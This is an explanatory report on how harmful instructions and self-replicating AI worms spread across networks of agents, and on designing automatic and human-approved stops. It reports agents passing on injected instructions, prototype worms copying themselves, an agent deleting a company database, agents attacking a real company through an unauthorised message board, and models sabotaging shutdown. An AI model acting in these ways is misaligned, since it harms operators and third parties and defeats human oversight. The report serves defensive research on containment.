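In the researchers' experiments, how fast an attack spread depended mainly on the agents' "heartbeat", a scheduled wake-up when an agent checks for work. They wrote that an attack could reach every connected agent "within minutes" if heartbeats were frequent, but they gave no measured times. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes would hold a harmful instruction for 15 minutes on average before passing it on.

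### Defences against harmful messages

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences with four of their five models, starting with warnings added to the agents' instructions. General advice to be careful cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. The most specific warnings, which forbade agents to change their settings on instructions from a message, web page or add-on, cut it to 37%.

OpenClaw's built-in controls worked better, but not all of them stopped the spread. One control restricts which commands an agent may run. Another, a sandbox, confines the agent's tools to a temporary environment and discards any changes when the session ends. The table shows the share of trials in which each stage of the attack succeeded.

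| What the agent did | No defence | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved the instruction | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Carried out the harmful command | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the instruction on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands prevented the immediate harm but barely changed the spread. The agents still passed on the instruction without running harmful commands, so an alarm that checked only for those commands would have missed them. In a separate set of 90 trials, the instruction remained in the agent's settings after five restarts, whereas a single restart had removed Code Red.

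The sandbox stopped every attack in the test because nothing could be saved permanently, but none of the 82 OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers collected from public pages enabled it. People who publish their configuration files may be less careful than others, so the share of all users who enable the sandbox is uncertain.

Zha and Wang found a similar tradeoff. Blocking an agent from sending messages stopped the spread, and blocking it from writing files stopped it from storing the attack, but an agent that can do neither is not much use. They proposed tracking where text comes from instead. While an agent can still take risky actions, their system stops it from rereading any file that outside text has influenced. The system also blocks risky actions once the agent has read something untrusted.

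This system blocked every attack tested on one framework, and ordinary work reportedly continued as before. The paper also proves that the system would stop this kind of spread if it caught every relevant action and labelled every piece of untrusted text. But the system's list of risky actions includes messages to other agents, so under the rule as written, an agent that has read an outside message can't contact other agents until something other than the language model clears it. This severely limits agents whose job is to exchange messages.

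Researchers ran all of these attacks in test systems they controlled. Zhang and colleagues expected real outbreaks to spread more slowly and succeed less often per hop. In a real channel, other conversations compete for an agent's attention, and a person may notice a strange request. Some operators also change the default settings, though the public configuration files suggest that few choose the settings that matter.

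### Spread from machine to machine

An agent can also spread by breaking into another computer and starting a copy of itself there. This is closer to how a traditional worm spreads, but the copy needs a language model. Even a fairly small one might take up five gigabytes, about 12 million times the size of Slammer's packet, and sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second line would take nearly seven minutes.

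*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype worm, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that avoids some of this copying. It runs on an openly available model small enough for a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. When the worm takes over a machine with such a processor, it can install the model there. Copies on weaker machines send their queries to a copy that has the model.

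In each of 15 runs, the worm ran unattended for seven days on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and simulated household devices. On average, it identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4. The paper gives 73.8% as the share of the network exploited, but that figure is the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited.

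Traditional worms carry a fixed attack, whereas this one generated a new attack for each machine. Only 44% of its attempts to take control succeeded. Most of the failures came from errors in the code it wrote, but other copies tried again until one got through. Once in control, it copied itself 88% of the time. It also read public advisories to exploit weaknesses published after its model's training ended. So although blocking port 1434 stopped Slammer, a defender can't rely on a single patch or signature to stop every copy of this worm.

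An average of 20.4 machines in a week is about one every eight hours. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged 5.1 hops, so each hop in that chain took no more than about 33 hours on average. The number of infected machines grew roughly in a straight line at first, rather than exponentially as Slammer's had, and then more slowly as only the difficult ones remained.

Delay does much less harm when a worm's growth is linear. At the average pace, a day's delay would let this worm take over about three more machines, rather than double several times. But a network of 33 machines leaves little room for exponential growth, and the copies reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same one. The worm might grow quite differently on a larger network.

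Guan and colleagues made the test easier for the worm than reality would be. They planted at least one weakness in every machine and ran no security software that might have interfered, whereas real networks mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. Prepared tools helped the worm copy itself. Its copies also shared a pool of graphics processors that was available from the start, so the researchers warned that the worm might spread more slowly in reality. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

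In other respects the prototype was weaker than a real attacker's worm might be. The researchers used a model from 2025 and deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. It rewrote its own code several times, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine it occupied. The researchers enforced its limits from outside that machine, as designers of throttles had learned to do.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a wider review of threats from agents, says the Toronto results are stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. It adds that isolating machines, segmenting networks, revoking stolen credentials and patching would still interrupt the spread.

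An experiment published a month earlier suggests a hop can be faster. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research had agents break into deliberately vulnerable web applications and install a working copy of a model and its instructions. A model with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's much more capable Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although it was installing another company's model because it has no access to its own parameters. A successful copy could then attack the next target.

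Each hop took about 50 minutes, according to TokenFeed, a news site and a weaker source than the study itself. If that is right, and every copy always had another vulnerable target, the number of copies could double about every two hours at a 33% success rate. Vulnerable targets would be much harder to find in the real world. A specialist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also pointed out that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm, and would be impractical for the most powerful models.

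### Household devices and a doubling time of days

On 12 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. In it, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether models could spread without powerful computers, by copying themselves across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and internet TV boxes. They concluded that small models might be months away from being able to do this, with a doubling time of days. Nobody could switch off such an outbreak from one central place.

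The estimate combines several separate experiments, and no small model completed the whole process. One small model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. A much larger model, GLM-5.2, spread across a test network of eight simulated Android devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a far smaller model on each device rather than a copy of itself.

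The devices in that test accepted commands through an open connection that required no password. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report, also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The forecast that small models will catch up by the end of 2026 assumes they keep improving at their past rate. Anthropic based that rate on a general index of model ability, which may not track skill at this task.

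The spread is expected to be slow mainly because of the hardware. Fifteen television boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 300-token reply takes nearly 13 minutes. Anthropic estimated that a small model running on such boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on one new device, and a larger one 71 to 150 hours.

Because copies of an agent would work at the same time, how long they take to spread would depend on how quickly their number doubles, not on the total amount of work. If every infected device hosted a working copy and the number doubled every 28 hours, two million infections would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Tom's Hardware instead calculated the total work at the fastest of these speeds, about 6,300 years for two million devices, and treated it as a sign that the threat was remote. The 25-day figure is an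 extreme case, because it assumes endless vulnerable devices and no failures, and the larger model needed 15 boxes for a single copy.

A doubling time of two days would give defenders nearly three days to isolate each infected device before it infected another. Internet providers with walled gardens could act that fast if someone told them which customers to isolate. Owners probably wouldn't notice that an infected television box was running slowly.

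Other kinds of agent might spread much faster. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the Anthropic researchers saying that replication might instead involve a powerful model that "breaches datacenters at a high pace". Their doubling time of days is for spread across cheap devices, and nobody has measured how fast powerful models spread outside small test networks.

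### How fast one agent can do damage

A single AI agent can cause serious damage even if the failure doesn't spread. In the best-known example, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, reportedly in nine seconds, which is about how long Slammer's infections took to double. Cutting the agent off from other agents would not have saved the data. Only a check before the deletion, or a copy that the agent could not reach, could have saved it.

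The nine seconds cover only the deletion, not the agent's earlier activity, and one incident can't show how often agents cause this kind of harm. But it does show that a language model's processing time offers little protection once the model has issued a destructive command, because a database runs the command at the same speed whoever sends it.

How much damage an agent can do depends on what its operator allows it to do, but those limits don't always hold when agents work together. Zha and Wang showed that an infected agent with few permissions could cause damage in a single hop by sending a message to a more powerful agent, which then carried out the attacker's commands with its own permissions.

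Agents can also harm one another without anything spreading between them. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (August 2026) described an Anthropic test in which three groups of agents shared a virtual machine. Each group had instructions to convert the same system into a different programming language. Because their instructions conflicted from the start, the groups began attacking one another to get control of the workspace.

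Estimates of the damage from a large outbreak are little more than informed guesses. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports a small survey of experts on what would happen if the ability to build such worms became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain.

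### How long people take to notice

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, gives the clearest evidence on the third clock. It began on 11 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, and then moved to contain them. The attack had ended a week earlier, so OpenAI's containment can't have stopped it.

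Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July but may have noticed it earlier. OpenAI's delay is more striking, because the company was running the agents and was supposed to be observing them. It connected them to the attack four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident separately and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

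If the attack had started with one agent and recruited the others at a steady rate, their number must have doubled at least every eight hours to reach 700 within three days. It could have grown much faster, since the totals don't show when each agent joined. They also don't show how many joined because of a message. Some may have arrived at the same idea independently, since they were all in the same evaluation.

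Blocking messages between agents will slow the attack if they are persuading one another. But if they all react to the same situation in the same way, as the machines with McAfee's faulty update did, blocking messages won't stop those that have already started. The volume of traffic on the board suggests that communication played a large part at Hugging Face, but communication may not explain all 700.

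People may notice some kinds of spread much sooner than others. A worm that carries its own language model has to move gigabytes of data. Tom's Hardware and the specialist in Live Science expected that traffic to stand out on a monitored network. A harmful instruction in a chat message would be harder to notice, because it is a few lines long and looks like the rest of the conversation. The silent carriers in Zhang and colleagues' tests would be harder still to find, because they did nothing wrong except pass the message on.

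As of mid-October 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a case of an AI agent spreading by itself outside a test. The agent worms, the Toronto prototype and the Palisade and Anthropic experiments all ran on systems that researchers had set up for them. The PocketOS deletion was a real incident, but it involved one agent. The attack on Hugging Face reached a real company and involved hundreds of agents, but they all belonged to a single operator. Once that operator knew what the agents had done, it could shut them down without asking anyone else.

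## Deciding which stops may act without a human

Even when one operator runs all the affected agents, a failure keeps spreading while someone notices it, diagnoses it and orders a stop. Software that acts before a human does avoids that delay, but it will sometimes stop agents that were working properly.

To decide which stops may act without a human, an operator has to estimate how quickly a failure spreads and does damage, compare that with how quickly people respond in practice, and estimate how much harm a false alarm would do. The operator can then decide how many agents a stop should reach, how long it should last and how easily someone can undo it.

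### An invented example

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents that exchange messages, and a harmful instruction has affected one of them. The staff need 90 minutes to notice, agree on what is happening and order a stop. That would be a respectable response time compared with the TanStack attack, in which the maintainers began marking the malicious versions as unsafe about 100 minutes after the first one appeared.

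The growth equation for worms gives the number of agents affected by the time the staff decide. If the number doubles every ten minutes, it doubles nine times before the decision and reaches about 500. If it doubles every minute, the failure reaches half of the agents within 17 minutes and nearly all of them long before the decision. If it doubles every two days, only about one agent is affected when the staff decide.

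People can therefore handle the two-day failure but not the one-minute failure. The ten-minute failure is a closer call, because another 90 minutes of discussion would raise the number of affected agents from 500 to about 72,000. As a rough rule, if the operator will accept A affected agents and the number doubles every D minutes, people have D × log₂A minutes to respond. A 90-minute response can hold a failure to 100 agents only if the doubling time is at least 14 minutes, and to ten agents only if at least 27 minutes.

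This calculation covers only spread. Isolation comes too late to save a database that an agent deletes within seconds, but even a slow stop prevents much of the damage from an agent that sends fraudulent messages all day.

### The price of a false alarm

Now suppose the company checks every agent once a minute, and the check wrongly flags a healthy agent one time in a million. With 100,000 agents, that is 144 million checks a day, so the software isolates about 144 healthy agents every day.

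Whether this is tolerable depends on what it prevents. An automatic stop is cheaper than waiting for a person when

λ(L_H − L_A) > F × C

Here λ is the average number of real outbreaks per day, L_H is the loss from an outbreak if the stop waits for a person, and L_A is the loss if software acts at once. F is the number of false stops per day that a person would have avoided, and C is the loss from each one.

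Suppose each affected agent does $1,000 of damage and isolation costs 50 cents a minute in lost work. The software isolates a suspicious agent for ten minutes, releases it, and isolates it again if it fails another check. A false alarm then costs $5, so 144 a day cost $720.

An affected agent runs for an average of one minute before a check catches it. It therefore runs for only one minute in 11, so the failure takes 11 times as long to double. After 90 minutes, the staff take over.

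| Doubling time without isolation | Affected after 90 minutes, no automatic stop | Affected after 90 minutes, automatic isolation | Isolation pays if such outbreaks happen at least once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | nearly 100,000 | about 290 | 380 years |
| 10 minutes | about 500 | about 2 | 2 years |
| 2 days | about 1 | about 1 | no benefit from slowing the spread |

Nobody knows how often real outbreaks will happen, since nobody has publicly confirmed one outside a test. With the last column, an operator doesn't need an exact rate and only has to judge whether to expect a ten-minute failure more often than once every two years.

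The result depends heavily on how long each stop lasts. If the software held each agent for 90 minutes until someone reviewed it, a false alarm would cost $45 instead of $5, not counting the reviewer's time. Holding agents that long would be justified only if an outbreak that doubled every ten minutes happened about every 11 weeks.

The example is favorable to automatic stops, partly because it assumes that the check eventually catches every affected agent. If the check never caught a fifth of them, a failure that doubles every minute without isolation would still double in under four minutes with it, and would reach nearly every agent before the staff acted.

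It also spreads the false alarms evenly, whereas one faulty rule could isolate all 100,000 agents at once. Suppose that happens once in ten years. If the agents come back automatically after ten minutes, the mistake costs $500,000, or $137 a day averaged over the decade. If a technician has to repair each one, as after the CrowdStrike failure, at $500 apiece, it costs $50 million, or $13,700 a day. That is 19 times the cost of all the ordinary false alarms combined, so an automatic stop that can't undo itself needs far stronger justification than one that can.

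### Where the comparison with worms fails

Worm containment relied on differences between infected and healthy machines, and many of these differences are weaker among agents. Contacting many new parties quickly was a good sign of a scanning worm, but a healthy agent does the same when it compares prices from 50 suppliers or gathers sources for a report. The HP throttle had this problem with web crawlers, but an administrator could list a few crawlers as exceptions. If half of a company's agents behave like crawlers, the list would have to exempt half of them from the throttle.

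A filter could recognise Slammer by its bytes, which were the same in every copy, but an agent can put the same harmful request in entirely new words. The filter then has to judge meaning, which usually requires another language model, and that model can make mistakes or be manipulated by the same message. Recipients also often can't verify another operator's alarm, because no standard test reproduces an agent's misbehaviour the way Vigilante reproduced an attack on a program.

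Sometimes there is no infected agent to isolate. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports tests of groups of language-model agents in a simulated stock market. A program outside the group sold stock, which lowered the price by 2.6%. Agents running a DeepSeek model sold too, and turned the fall into a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% of runs with 300. No attacker had compromised these agents, and the falling price alone was enough to make them sell. Quarantining infected agents would therefore not have prevented the crashes, though limiting how fast agents could sell might have helped. Agents running another model, Luna, did not trade on price changes alone and made no difference to the market, so the danger depends partly on how many agents behave the same way.

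Agents might also work against the stop itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law handles the power to halt machines, reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those situations were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless ones, the rate of misbehaviour linked to resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest of the motives tested. Even so, relying on an agent's cooperation would be unwise. Perez points out that a model only produces text, and an ordinary program carries out the actions. An operator can stop that program by cancelling its passwords or closing its connections, whatever the model writes.

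Defenders have one advantage against AI agents that they lacked against Slammer. Slammer infected independent machines, but many agents depend on models that a few companies run in their own data centres. If one of those companies stops answering requests, every agent that depends on its model can no longer decide what to do next.

An episode in June 2026 showed how quickly and bluntly this can happen. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order concerned a way around the models' safeguards, not a spreading failure. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after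 the order.

A provider could thus stop an outbreak among its customers' agents faster than the customers could agree to stop it. But it would also stop uninfected agents, some of which might be doing work that people depend on. To stop fewer of those, it would need to know beforehand which accounts run which agents.

Central cut-off also leaves gaps. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies usually control these. Stopping the model does not cancel orders the agent has already placed, and its program may switch to another provider's model. Agents that run on openly available models need no provider. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that an AI system that has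 spread across personal computers would be much harder to shut down than one in data centres. The Toronto worm and Anthropic's household-device experiments involved systems of this kind, so central cut-off is weakest against the failures that most resemble worms.

### Circuit breakers for networks of agents

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give networks of agents a similar circuit breaker, which slows or halts activity when some measurement passes a limit.

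*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes the broadest circuit breaker. It describes a hypothetical market, separated from the open internet, in which agents trade services. The breaker would monitor the whole market rather than single agents. It would first charge the most active agents more or slow their service, and could eventually pause everything non-essential.

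In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also suggest hard limits on each agent. *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) describes three breakers, kept separate so that one can still work if another fails. One isolates a single agent, one suspends a chain of tasks, and one cuts off the part of the system around a critical fault. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) addresses agents that refuse a harmful request at first but give way after many attempts. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. It has not become law.

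| Proposal | What starts the stop | Who decides on release or review |
|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | A surge in transactions, one group seizing resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast | The system resumes once the anomaly has a diagnosis and any necessary containment |
| Reid and colleagues | An agent exceeds a limit on its actions, resources or use of tools | Not set out |
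| *Intelligence Entropy Principle* | Three failed deliveries by one agent | The agent itself, after self-repair |
| *Intelligence Entropy Principle* | Two failed audits in a row | A person, after repairing the cause |
| *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* | An agent's refusals weaken to a critical level | A separate adjudicating body |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An order from the Secretary after a defined incident | The Secretary on a petition, then a court |

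The proposals vary, but most let software start a stop and have people decide about the serious ones afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues want authorised overseers to be able to stop single agents or all activity, but add that automated systems may need some of the same powers because they can react at superhuman speed. The bill is the exception, since a person has to start the stop, and only after an incident.

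The papers mostly omit exact limits. Tomašev and colleagues name things to measure but give no values, and they say researchers still have to build and evaluate such markets. Reid and colleagues call the choice of thresholds "non-trivial". *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* leaves its thresholds and monitoring method for later work. Setting these values is the hard part because F in the inequality depends on them.

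The trading simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* is the closest thing to a test. Two safeguards, which the paper calls a fast path and hard limits, together stopped both the crashes that agents caused and those they made worse. This is encouraging for automatic limits, but they are unusually easy to use in a stock market, where prices and orders are numbers, everyone trades through one exchange, and a bad trade is simple to define. None of this is true of agents that are run by different companies and exchange ordinary messages.

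Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can stop a failure that is spreading across platforms. No standards body has brought the operators together to arrange a joint stop, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business. Operators therefore have good reason to hesitate, and hesitating adds to the 90 minutes.

### The case for automatic stops

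Human inattention may be as important a reason as speed for letting software act without a human. People who watch a system that almost never fails soon stop watching closely. Perez gives two examples from older technologies. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. In February 2026, a man was trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past. None of them pressed the stop button, although it was marked, it worked, and anyone could use it. The danger there was visible, and a failure among agents would be much harder to see.

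Many AI systems also lack a working way to stop them. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. Among the incidents involving highly autonomous systems where a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technical means and only five lacked the legal authority. Most of those systems were vehicles, robots or software agents, so the figures aren't specific to networks of language-model agents, but they suggest that many operators need to build a stop before they debate who may use it.

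### The case for human authority

The best argument for keeping people in charge is that stopping can itself do harm, and a rule may not cover every case where it does. A chemical plant can explode if someone shuts it down in the wrong order. An agent halted while moving patients' records between two systems might leave some records in neither. Revoking stolen credentials is usually the right response, but it could set off ChainDrop's payload, and a rule that nobody had updated would have revoked them anyway.

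Most of the measured evidence on spread also describes cases slow enough for people to respond. They would have hours or days to act against the Toronto worm, or against spread at the rate Anthropic estimates for household devices, provided they notice the failure. With a doubling time of two days, an automatic stop would cause daily false alarms for almost no benefit.

But human authority doesn't guarantee a careful decision. People ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 on evidence that the government did not fully disclose and Anthropic disputed, and it was stopped worldwide for 19 days. Human control also requires somebody on duty with the power to act. Ninety minutes is realistic on a weekday afternoon but may not be on a Friday night, which is when Slammer started, by American time.

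### The case for prevention

Operators can avoid much of the choice by making failures spread less easily. If the company in the example divided its 100,000 agents into 100 groups of 1,000 and let nothing pass between groups without a check, even a failure that doubled every minute would reach at most one group, or 1% of the agents. The damage would fall from $100 million to $1 million. This protection would work without a detector, even while the staff were asleep.

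*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, supports the idea. It reports research in which cascading errors were most likely when all agents drew on a shared pool, while decentralised arrangements absorbed errors locally. Tomašev and colleagues likewise propose dividing their market into smaller ones joined by slow, monitored gateways.

Limited permissions reduce the damage in a similar way. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however persuasive the message it receives. If an agent needs a dangerous permission, the operator can delay the final effect of using it. Perez suggests holding a payment before it settles, or keeping deleted files recoverable for a time. Reid and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before transactions between organisations become final. If PocketOS's database had remained recoverable for 24 hours,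 the speed of the nine-second deletion would hardly have mattered, because people would have had time to respond.

Prevention takes ongoing work, however, and every useful agent makes it harder to maintain. Companies deploy agents to act without approval and work with other companies' agents. An agent that belongs to two groups creates a path between them, and a harmless-looking request can exploit a more powerful agent's permissions. Firewalls had the same weakness, because one infected laptop could carry a worm past them.

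### Slowing first, halting later

A mixed design lets software take minor, reversible actions and leaves disruptive ones to people. The software slows an agent that behaves oddly, or isolates it for a few minutes, and tells the staff. A halt that covers many agents or lasts for hours needs a person's approval. In the example, ten-minute isolation held the one-minute failure to about 290 agents instead of nearly all of them, so some agents were still unaffected when the staff arrived. The HP throttle followed the same principle with its one-second delays.

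The difficult case is a failure so fast or so well hidden that isolating single agents can't contain it for 90 minutes. The operator might then want software to pause all 100,000 agents. It could require five alarms within one minute, which would happen by chance about once in 25 years if false alarms were independent. A ten-minute pause would cost $500,000, so false pauses would cost an average of $20,000 a year. By the inequality, even a stop this wide appears well worth its cost.

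But false alarms among agents are unlikely to be independent. A piece of news may send thousands of agents to the same website within a minute, and a new version of the model may make them all send slightly more messages. If such false alarms paused everything once a month, it would cost $6 million a year, and customers would soon demand that the company switch the breaker off. An attacker who learned the rule could also set off five alarms at will.

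Requiring human approval for wide halts mainly protects against this kind of shared error, which is hard to estimate in advance. It seems reasonable to relax that requirement only where a short pause is known to be harmless and the failure could spread in minutes. Even then, the pause should end automatically unless a person extends it. Where a pause might hurt people, as in a hospital, software could block new contacts between agents and let existing work continue.

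### Release, appeal and practice

Automatic release limits the disruption from false alarms, but it can also return an affected agent to work. The agents in the OpenClaw experiments still carried the harmful instruction after five restarts, so an operator has to restore an agent's settings and memory from a clean copy before releasing it permanently. *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* lets an agent re-register after repairing itself. That rule may suit a crashed program, but it would be risky for a compromised one, which could falsely report a repair.

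Perez recommends that a public authority's order to stop a system state its reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. The order should also specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the operator has met them. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for resuming. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. A court could review the order after that.

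A week may be acceptable for a rare order against a large company, but it would be far too slow for the 144 healthy agents that software isolates every day. At 50 cents a minute, isolating an agent for a week would cost about $5,000, compared with $5 for ten minutes. For small automatic stops, a short time limit replaces an appeal, and people need to hear complaints only from owners whose agents the software isolates repeatedly.

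All of these arrangements depend on a response time that most operators have never measured. A drill would show whether the 90 minutes is realistic. Operators could plant a harmless instruction in a test group of agents, then time how long staff take to notice it, find someone with authority, block the spread and restore the agents. Exercises with model providers and other operators would matter most, since an outbreak that doubles every minute leaves no time to look up a missing contact. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) offers a benchmark for one part of the response, the switches that halt an agent from outside without modifying it.

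There is little direct evidence on how much drills help. After the escalator death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the stop buttons. Perez notes that when the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign helped, but reminding people takes little effort.

### Abuse of the trigger

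Anything that can stop an agent quickly can also be used to harm whoever depends on it. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, a malicious program designed to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely.

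A stop command needs proof of who sent it and that the sender has authority over the agent. The check has to run outside the agent, because the agent might obey an impostor or ignore its real owner. A command to release a stopped agent needs the same protection, because an attacker who can forge one can restart an outbreak.

Cancelling a stolen credential is harder when operators share no central system. According to Reid and colleagues, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which works badly for agents that run for months.

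Requiring several alarms helps only if they come from different people. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human owners. That is an average of about 88 agents per owner, so one person could supply five alarms. A network that counts alarms should count the verified owners behind them instead of the agents.

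Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from the agents to keep them from learning to avoid it. Secrecy also makes deliberate false alarms harder, but an owner who can't find out why an agent was stopped can't contest the decision. An independent reviewer who sees the rule and the evidence could settle such disputes without publishing either.
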